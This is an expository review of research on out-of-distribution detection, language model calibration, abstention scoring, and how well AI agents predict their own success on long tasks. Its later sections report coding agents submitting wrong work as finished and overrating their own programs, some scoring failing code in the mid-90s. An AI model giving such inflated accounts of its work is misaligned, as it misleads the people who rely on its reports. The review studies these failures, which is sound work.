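Generative models avoid the problem of learning only what separates the classes, but they can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar inputs than to the kind of data they were trained on. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports that Glow, a generative model trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, gave a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The same happened when a model trained on pictures of clothing was tested on handwritten digits. However,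 a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) disputes how general this effect is. It traces the most severe cases to particular designs, including Glow, and finds that the effect is weaker in more flexible models but still occurs under some conditions.

Li and colleagues' objection would hold even for a perfect generative model. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar ones come from a normal distribution with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. An accurate model of the familiar inputs gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood. But 2 is about 7.4 times as probable under the unfamiliar distribution as under the familiar one, while for −2 the ratio is about 0.0025. Ranking inputs by the accurate model's likelihood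 gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model whose mean is far below zero gives about 0.92, because it assigns lower likelihoods to larger numbers, which happens to be the right order for these unfamiliar inputs. If their mean were −2, the same model would rank them in the wrong order.

A detector needs the ratio of the two probabilities, and computing it requires some idea of what the unfamiliar inputs will be like.

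### Whether the benchmarks are at fault

Many of the tests are flawed, which may also explain poor results. *ICONIC-444* (2026) lists low resolution, limited diversity and contamination among the faults of older benchmarks. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) notes that researchers who relabeled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images found 2,597 that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. Benchmarks normally count those images as familiar, so a detector loses points for flagging them.

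Benchmarks have other faults that make detectors look better than they are. They often take familiar and unfamiliar images from different collections, which also differ in photographic style. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that detectors are more sensitive to such changes in appearance than to new classes. A high score may therefore mean only that the detector responded to the difference in style.

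*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that the network had been trained on one benchmark's "unfamiliar" class, and that examples from that class were also in the data used to fit the detector. The audited detector still brought no benefit after the leak was removed.

The most important evidence against OOD detection doesn't depend on these faults. In the dog experiment, familiar and unfamiliar images came from the same collection, so no difference in source could distort the result. Guérin and colleagues' perfect detector made no detection errors but still missed mistakes on familiar images. Better benchmarks would measure detectors more accurately, but the detectors would still measure unfamiliarity rather than error. *OODBench* (2026) describes a gradual shift in the field toward detecting failures instead of only new classes.

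### The Invisible Gorilla Effect

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a common exception to the usual assumption that inputs are easier to detect the more they differ from the training data. They trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign using photographs without ink marks, then tested detectors on photographs with ink drawn on the skin. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the reddish lesions, than for black ink, although black ink looks less like anything in the training images.

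The name refers to an experiment in which people counted basketball passes between players in white shirts and often overlooked a person in a black gorilla suit. Anthony and colleagues propose that detectors similarly detect objects more readily when they resemble whatever the network uses for its main task.

To check whether the color itself was responsible, the researchers digitally recolored the color charts that appear in some of the photographs, and the effect persisted. A further experiment used chest X-rays, on which the heart appears bright, and a network trained to recognize an enlarged heart. Detectors found small bright squares more easily than dark ones, with an AUROC difference of 6.3%. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, dark squares became easier to find, by 4.3%. This is good evidence that the effect depends on what the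 network has learned to look for and not on the squares themselves.

The full study covered 40 detection methods, seven benchmarks and three network designs. On the two sets of real skin photographs, feature-based methods lost an average of 7.1 points of AUROC when the color differed from that of the lesions, while confidence-based methods lost 1.5. However, the confidence-based methods had lower scores to begin with. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.77 on the real color charts, whereas the best feature-based methods reached about 0.95 even for charts in dissimilar colors. No method exceeded 0.75 on ink in dissimilar colors.

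These misses matter because the ink also reduced diagnostic accuracy, by 20 points for purple ink and nine points for black. An unfamiliarity cue would therefore tend not to appear when the network had become much less reliable.

The gap may arise because the Mahalanobis formula discounts deviations along directions in which the network's features already vary a lot. Anthony and colleagues found that differences in ink color mostly lie along those directions. Removing the five directions most sensitive to color narrowed the gap for several methods. The researchers identified these directions from the color charts and then tested on ink, so the correction carried over to a new kind of object, but it still required examples of colored objects. Randomly varying the colors during training gave inconsistent results, and strong variation lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary images by 5.5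 points.

### Monitoring a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied Guérin and colleagues' standard to a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They tested three monitors that reject images before or after the network has processed them:

- The first checks the operational design domain, meaning the conditions for which engineers designed the system. It rejects an image if the aircraft's position or angle is outside the planned approach.
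- The second is an OOD monitor. It measures brightness, color saturation, entropy and the amount of edges in the image, and rejects values that are extreme for the training data. It doesn't use the network.
- The third checks whether values inside the network fall within the ranges seen for correct detections in training.

The test had 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways, all absent from training. In the table, the first three columns of figures are shares of all images, and the last is the share of rejections in which the network was actually wrong:

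| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors let through | Correct outputs rejected | Justified rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Design conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar image (OOD) | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Network's internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Dario and colleagues emphasize that the monitors complement each other, since together they catch almost half of the errors. However, the network is wrong on 20% of all images, so a monitor that rejected images at random would be justified 20% of the time. The OOD monitor's rejections were justified 21% of the time, so on these images, being unusual by its four measures had almost nothing to do with whether the network was wrong. Rejections by the monitor that used the network's internal values were justified nearly twice as often as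 random ones would be.

The order reversed when the researchers added fog, blur, noise and excess brightness. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The OOD monitor caught all of these errors, while the internal monitor caught about one in 17, probably because the noise had disrupted the values it relied on. But the OOD monitor rejected 99.8% of images under even the mildest noise, although the network was still right on 68%. It also had blind spots, such as one kind of moderate blur, where it caught only 6 of every 39 errors.

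A warning system might still be right to flag every image with mild noise. If the pilot could find the runway in more than 68% of such images, the system should show a cue on all of them. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out plainly abnormal images first and using the internal monitor on the rest. They also conclude that all three monitors reject too many correct outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

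### Where OOD detection works

OOD detection is very reliable when the unfamiliar inputs are plainly irrelevant and designers know what they will look like. Software that diagnoses eye disease from retinal photographs may receive a chest X-ray by mistake and produce a diagnosis anyway. In *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), researchers at the medical AI company VUNO built a filter for such images from 39 simple measurements, such as how round the visible area is and whether the corners are dark. The filter's AUROC was 1.000. Its fastest version correctly classified 99.9% of 15,234 images from a separate test set and took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor.

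The researchers had trained the filter on many irrelevant images, including brain scans, X-rays and skin photographs. Li and colleagues consider this kind of "other" class workable when its examples resemble the inputs the system will later receive. Here, an unfamiliar input also leads to a wrong answer, because no diagnosis of eye disease from a chest X-ray can be right.

Diseases missing from the training data are much harder to detect. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on skin photographs and tissue images that included such diseases. One of the strongest had an average AUROC of 0.755, and a threshold that accepted 95% of cases of known diseases also accepted 73% of cases of unknown ones. The paper's own system asks a physician about borderline cases, up to 5% of the total, and adjusts the scores of later cases that resemble them. This raised the AUROC to 0.819 and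 lowered the share of unknown cases accepted to 60%. The study used the datasets' labels in place of physicians' answers, so feedback from real physicians, who sometimes make mistakes, might help less.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, defend out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as one layer among several. Engineers justify the use of a safety-critical system with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe under stated conditions. Test results support the argument only within those conditions, so engineers need to know when the system has left them. An OOD detector can help them tell, even if the system often performs well outside those conditions. Hodge and colleagues accept that an unfamiliar input is not necessarily unsafe and that a detector's accuracy doesn't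 establish how safe the whole system is.

They also describe how engineers can use the detector to track changes in the inputs over time, rather than to warn anyone about a single case. These changes may be sudden, as when the lights fail in a warehouse where a robot works, or slow, as when crops grow around a farm robot. If a change lasts, the data the engineers used to test and recalibrate the system may no longer represent its work, and they should collect new examples. False alarms on individual inputs do less harm here because the engineers are looking for a trend and the detector does not interrupt the user.

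## How well language models judge their own answers

An image classifier gives each class a probability, which serves as its confidence score. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token's probability depends on how the answer is worded as well as what it says. To estimate the chance that an answer is right, designers use these token probabilities, ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, compare several of its answers to the same question, or train a classifier on the model's activations, the values it computes internally while answering.

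### Token probabilities and stated percentages

When the answer is a single letter, as on a multiple-choice test, its token probability works much like a classifier's softmax score. For longer answers, software can average the token probabilities, which measures how likely the model is to produce that text rather than the alternatives. A correct answer may score low because there are many ways to phrase it. Popular misconceptions may also score high because the training text often repeats them.

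Kadavath and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem of wording by having a model judge a proposed answer "true" or "false" and using the probability of "true" as the model's confidence, according to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025).

Token probabilities are harder to use with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning usually settles the answer, so the final tokens get probabilities near 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. In a test by Damani and colleagues, average token probabilities had an ECE of 0.36, but also the highest AUROC of all the methods compared, 0.72. The small differences among the high probabilities therefore helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and recalibration could have used them.

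Users can ask any model to state its confidence as a percentage, including commercial models whose developers don't release token probabilities. But the percentage is generated text, and it may have little to do with the model's chance of being right. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with three to nine billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct. A measure based on their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better.

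Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found well-calibrated information about accuracy along one direction in the models' activations. The confidence percentage that the models stated depended on another direction, almost perpendicular to the first. When the researchers adjusted the activations to make the stated percentage match the internal estimate, calibration error fell substantially.

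### Agreement among repeated answers

A model that lacks a fact often gives a different answer each time it is asked. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, measures this kind of disagreement. In its simplest form, software samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

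H = −Σ p_c ln(p_c)

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. Suppose a model answers ten times when asked where diplomats signed a certain treaty:

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 Vienna | 0 |
| 8 Vienna, 2 Geneva | 0.50 |
| 4 Vienna, 3 Geneva, 2 Paris, 1 Rome | 1.28 |

The grouping matters because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. If the eight Vienna answers in the second row were all worded differently and the software counted each wording as a separate answer, the entropy would be 2.16, and the model would look less certain than in the third row. Semantic entropy is not a probability, so someone has to convert it to one, using examples with known answers, before software can compare it with the user's chance of success.

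Sampling misses an error that the model repeats every time, because low entropy shows only that the answers are consistent. If the diplomats signed the treaty in Geneva, the ten identical answers in the first row are all wrong, yet their entropy is zero. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it always answered 2 or 3, although the word has one D. With only two different answers, the entropy cannot exceed 0.69, compared with 1.10 for the three birthdays.

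### Classifiers trained on activations

A classifier trained on a language model's activations learns which internal patterns accompany wrong answers. It can detect errors that aren't apparent from the text, but not errors whose activations resemble those of correct answers. Such errors could occur when the model has learned a falsehood as thoroughly as a fact.

Such a classifier also depends on the questions used to train it. Damani and colleagues trained a simple one on the final layer of a reasoning model. Its ECE was 0.10 on questions like those in its training data and 0.38 on other datasets, and its AUROC was barely above chance on both (0.55 and 0.53). This seems to conflict with Miao and Ungar's result, but Damani and colleagues used only the final layer of one model, and other layers may hold more information about accuracy.

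### Calibration before and after post-training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) and other early work showed that models could express calibrated confidence when researchers asked in the right way.

Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, should produce good calibration. If the model's probabilities were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would reduce the training loss, so training tends to remove the error. Training with the same loss made the image classifiers of 2017 overconfident, probably because they could fit almost every training example. A language model cannot fit almost all of its vast training text, so confident mistakes keep adding to its loss.

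Developers then put the model through post-training, which often rewards it for answers that people prefer. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, noted that post-training reduces hallucinations (plausible but false statements) but worsens calibration. OpenAI's pretrained GPT-4 model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others, made its calibration worse. After post-training, the model's probabilities no longer have to match how often its answers are true, because the reward depends on something else.

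Post-training also affects which estimate works best. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that for models trained on human preferences, the confidence percentages the models stated were better calibrated than their token probabilities. In the small models described above, token probabilities worked better.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist partly because of how developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". The expected score of a guess is therefore its probability of being right, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know".

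Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. One responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40 and scores 60%. The other guesses on those 40, gets four right and scores 64%. The second model ranks higher, although it gave 36 wrong answers and the first gave none.

The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its grading guide suggested that an admission of uncertainty might score below a fair answer containing a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that adding a few special tests for hallucination would change much. They propose changing the main tests, so that the instructions state a confidence threshold t and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of an answer is then

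p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, while one with a 70% chance has an expected score of −0.2, so the model should abstain.

Better grading would not give a model knowledge it lacks. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. But they reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a system could answer only the questions it can resolve by lookup or calculation and say "I don't know" to the rest.

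### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers commonly train reasoning models with the same all-or-nothing scoring, a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues instead had the model state a confidence q with each answer and used the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81.

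If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q equals p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by reporting the answer's true chance of being right and, since p² grows with p, by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The reward needs both the confidence penalty and the point for a right answer. With the penalty alone, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would receive no penalty, while an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success and a stated confidence of 0.3 would have an expected penalty of 0.21. Adding the point gives the honest attempt an expected reward of 0.09. With the usual logarithmic penalty, the deliberately wrong answer would still score better, because its reward would be 0 and the honest attempt's expected reward would be −0.31, even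 with the point included.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on two paragraphs of text. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the examples so that the model would sometimes lack the information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets:

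| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other datasets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward evidently claimed near-certainty almost every time. On similar questions, its ECE and error rate were both 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence did not help identify the errors. A warning system using that confidence would almost never show a cue.

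Training with the calibration reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on similar questions and hardly affected accuracy. Most of the benefit came from the reward itself. Prompting the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the calibration reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without such an analysis.

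On other datasets, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still 21 points. The model sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 100%. An AUROC of 0.68 means a wrong answer scored higher than a right one in about a third of comparisons, so many errors would still score above a threshold.

### Stated confidence in 2026

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 commercial models to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state the probability that each answer was right. Some questions required exact calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts the models could hardly know, such as the color of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. One volunteer answered the same questions, with internet access and one minute for each.

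The main measure was the Brier score, for which lower is better. The study compares it with 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses among four options and always says 25%. That is a misleading standard for a model that is right more often, because outcomes near 50% are harder to predict. A fairer comparison is the score the model would get if it always stated its own overall accuracy, which the table gives in the fourth column:

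| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
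| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

The best models' confidence was clearly informative and about as good as the volunteer's. Claude Opus 4.1 did worse than the 0.1875 standard but better than a constant confidence, so its percentages were still somewhat useful. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's percentages were worse than useless unless recalibrated. It was one of the newer models in the study, so a recent release date does not guarantee good calibration.

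On the questions about unknowable facts, the better models usually stated 25% confidence but were right more often than that, which would lead to false cues rather than missed ones. The study is small, its questions are deliberately unusual, and developers have since released stronger models, so its ECE values are weak evidence of how well today's models are calibrated in everyday use.

### Abstention in 2026

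*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a newer benchmark of difficult factual questions. A right answer gains a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining to answer neither gains nor loses one. The net score runs from −100 to 100. The leading models scored only slightly above 0 when Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the benchmark, launched it in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models had a positive score, and the best reached 13.

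Artificial Analysis released a harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in October 2026, after removing questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on its leaderboard, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to the other 9%. It was therefore right about 87% of the time when it gave a full answer. But it gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none, to about 57% of the questions it did not get right.

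Artificial Analysis calls this last figure the hallucination rate. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, 4%. A low rate can reflect good judgment about when to answer, but it can also come from declining too often, and a model that never answered would have a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, which has under two billion parameters, had the next lowest rate, 8%.

Developers have to choose between these goals. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error.

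How confident a model should be before it answers without a warning depends on how reliably the user could find the answer on their own. On the benchmark, a wrong answer loses one point, so a model gets the highest net score by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. But a user who could find the answer with 90% reliability needs a warning whenever the model's chance is below 90%. A model tuned to the benchmark would answer many questions that it should have flagged for that user.

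### Removing evidence from a video

In January 2026, Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested whether a model becomes less confident when it has less to go on. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and stated its confidence. It saw up to 18 frames of each video in one condition and six in the other. The system accepted an answer if the confidence was at least 0.71:

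| | Up to 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate without a threshold | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.832 | 0.804 |
| Median stated confidence | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Share of questions accepted | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 9.4% | 9.3% |

When the model lost two thirds of the frames, its error rate rose by only 3.8 points and its average confidence fell by 2.8. Ortiz concludes from the small drop in confidence that the model does not "know when it does not know", but a reliability estimate should follow the chance of being right, not the number of frames. The threshold also worked, since the system accepted fewer answers and their error rate did not increase. In Ortiz's main example, the model gave a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.70 after losing most of the frames, and the threshold would have rejected it.

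The token probabilities better support Ortiz's conclusion. When the model saw only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability of its chosen answer fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. With 300 questions, part of that difference could be due to chance.

The model also used only a few values for its stated confidence, such as 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so raising the threshold from 0.71 to 0.83 had almost no effect on which answers the system accepted. A warning system could not adapt such a score precisely to each user's chance of success.

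### Recalibrating language model judges

Developers also use language models as judges that estimate whether another model's answer is right. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, an audit from September 2026, examined whether recalibrating a judge on one kind of task helps on another. Eight small judges scored answers in eight domains, including mathematics, programming and summarization. The researchers fitted each judge's recalibration on one domain and tested it on another, for 448 combinations in all. These are the results for four of the methods:

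| Recalibration | Average change in Brier score | Combinations made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, one other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, one other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 labeled answers from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

All four methods helped on average because the original scores were very poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.393. Platt scaling was riskier because it fits two numbers instead of one, and there were only 24 labeled answers per domain to fit them on. In about a fifth of the fits, it made the judge's score almost constant. The risk was greater for better judges. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest judge tested, Platt scaling fitted on another domain raised the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while fitting it on 16 answers from the new domain lowered the score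 by the same amount.

Comparing the accuracy of the answers in the old and new domains does not reliably predict these failures. Afrin and Shihab give an example in which a judge scores half the answers 0.25 and half 0.75, and in the first domain both scores match how often the answers are right. In the second domain, the answers scored 0.25 are right 75% of the time, and those scored 0.75 are right 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% in both domains, but every score in the second is wrong by 0.5. In the experiments, too, the difference in accuracy was only weakly related to the effect of Platt scaling, with a correlation of 0.25 that fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers.

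They also prove that no method can guarantee good calibration in a new domain without labeled answers from it or assumptions about how the domains are related. Sixteen labels were enough to improve the probabilities in most cases, but temperature scaling left the judges' average AUROC at 0.611, which means their scores still ranked a wrong answer above a right one in nearly two of every five comparisons.

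## How well AI agents predict success on long tasks

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A programming agent might read a bug report, search the code, edit several files, run tests and submit its changes. Someone deciding whether to rely on that work needs to know the probability that the final result is correct, which can be very different from the model's confidence in any one step.

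### From single steps to whole tasks

Confidence scores for individual steps don't determine an agent's chance of completing the whole task, even if every score is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a task has ten steps and an agent has a 95% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of getting all ten right is about 60% if its errors are independent, 95% if they always occur together, and 50% if no attempt contains more than one.

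Steps also affect each other. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) notes that an early misjudgment can amplify later errors. But an agent may repair an early mistake, so whether a step succeeded can depend on what happens afterwards, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten recent coding agents on single programming requests and on chains of 20 requests, in which each agent built on its own earlier code. The agents completed 95% of the single requests on average, but only 51% of the chains. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from working code.

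An agent can estimate its chance of success before, during or after a task. An estimate beforehand helps the user decide whether to hand over the task, one during the work could help stop a failing attempt early, and one afterwards helps the user decide whether to check the result.

### Coding agents that overestimate their work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) compared all three on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems that typically require changes to several files. For each of three models, one agent attempted the task and a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. The estimating agent could read files but not run code.

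| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after, when told to look for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| ECE after | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE after, when told to look for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

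After the work, the estimates were 34 to 55 points too high on average. Their AUROC was barely above the 0.5 of random guessing.

All three models ranked the tasks by likelihood of success slightly better before any solution existed than after reading the finished one. The differences could be due to chance, since with 100 tasks the 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC after reading the solution runs from 0.46 to 0.70. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution draws attention away from what made the task difficult. In one case, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the exact name of a browser setting would be hard to find. The estimate made after seeing a tidy solution was 82%, but the solution failed.

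The researchers asked the agents to estimate their chance of success at 25%, 50% and 75% of their steps. Confidence fell between the first and last estimates on 71% of tasks for GPT-5.2-Codex and 97% for Claude Opus 4.5. These drops were almost useless for predicting failure, because confidence fell about as much on tasks the agents solved as on those they failed. Claude's fell slightly more on the tasks it solved, by 46 points compared with 38. A cue triggered by falling confidence would therefore have interrupted both successful and failing work.

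Telling the estimating agent to look for bugs worked better. It gave at least a 70% chance of success to 45% of failed tasks, down from 72%. In one case, a reviewing agent without this instruction gave an 85% chance to a small change that added a field to a list. The agent looking for bugs correctly noticed that another part of the program would still leave the field out, and gave the change 25%.

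For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction only made the estimates more pessimistic, lowering them by 11 points on solved tasks and 12 on failed ones. The reductions were 5 and 18 points for Gemini, and 8 and 16 for Claude. The larger reductions on failed tasks suggest that these two models found real faults, though neither difference was statistically significant. The search for bugs also more than doubled the cost of each estimate, from $0.23 to $0.52.

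### What a cue at 0.7 would catch

Suppose a user would solve 70% of these tasks alone, so a cue appears whenever the estimated chance of success is below 0.7. On average across the three models, 72 of every 100 attempts failed. The cue would appear on about 20 of these 72 failures after an ordinary review, and on about 40 if the reviewer looked for bugs.

The cue would also appear on some of the 28 successes. If the estimates ranked attempts no better than chance, about eight successes would get the cue in an ordinary review. About 71% of all cues would then fall on failed attempts, no more than if the software had placed them at random.

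Recalibration can correct the average estimate. When Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the estimates GPT-5.2-Codex made after the work, the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But Platt scaling keeps the estimates in the same order, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58.

With so little information to distinguish the tasks the agent solved from those it failed, most recalibrated estimates would have to be close to the overall success rate of 35%. A user whose cue appears when the estimate is below 0.7 would see it on nearly every task, including the 35 that the agent solved. A user who could solve only 20% of the tasks alone would almost never see it. Warning the first user almost always and the second almost never is sensible on average, and the recalibrated score is a clear improvement for the first user, who would otherwise accept many failures without a warning. But that user would learn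 only that the agent usually fails at this kind of work, and would get almost no help in identifying which tasks it failed.

### Betting on their own success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) studied how a model's estimates of its own success affect its decisions. They first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them.

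In a second experiment, each model received a series of nine contracts. If it accepted one, it earned $1 for solving the task and lost $1 for failing. The model could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could solve would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

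Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more contracts. By the fifth, it was accepting about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and earned roughly nothing. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, but their ability to rank the tasks barely improved. Declining contracts at random would not have raised their expected profit, so they must have been making better use of a ranking they already had.

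The models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates. If a model estimates an 80% chance of success, a contract appears to earn 60 cents on average, but it loses 20 cents on average if the real chance is 40%. An inflated estimate causes the same kind of error in the over-trust rule.

The last experiment used 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software problems. Ten models estimated their chance of success after every tool call and again after submitting their work. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at ranking tasks by their chance of success after finishing than after their first step. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

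Confidence rose in the Sonnet models, whereas Kaddour and colleagues observed it falling. One possible reason is that Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent about its own progress, while Kaddour and colleagues gave a separate agent the record of the work. The models and tasks also differed.

### Newer agents

Several experiments from the second half of 2026 include newer, more capable models than those in either study, and the results depend heavily on the task.

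Coding agents still often submit wrong work as finished. Cuadron and Gupta tested ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The agents usually submitted their work once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed a mistake. The researchers also asked five recent models to judge finished code without telling them who had written it, and the models were right 53% of the time.

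In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to score programs they had just written, on a scale from 0 to 100, and compared the scores with hidden test results. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, and on several runs it gave a score in the mid-90s to a program that scored below 50 on the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points, so cues based on its scores would be too pessimistic. The study is preliminary, but it shows that a newer model can err in the opposite direction from its predecessor.

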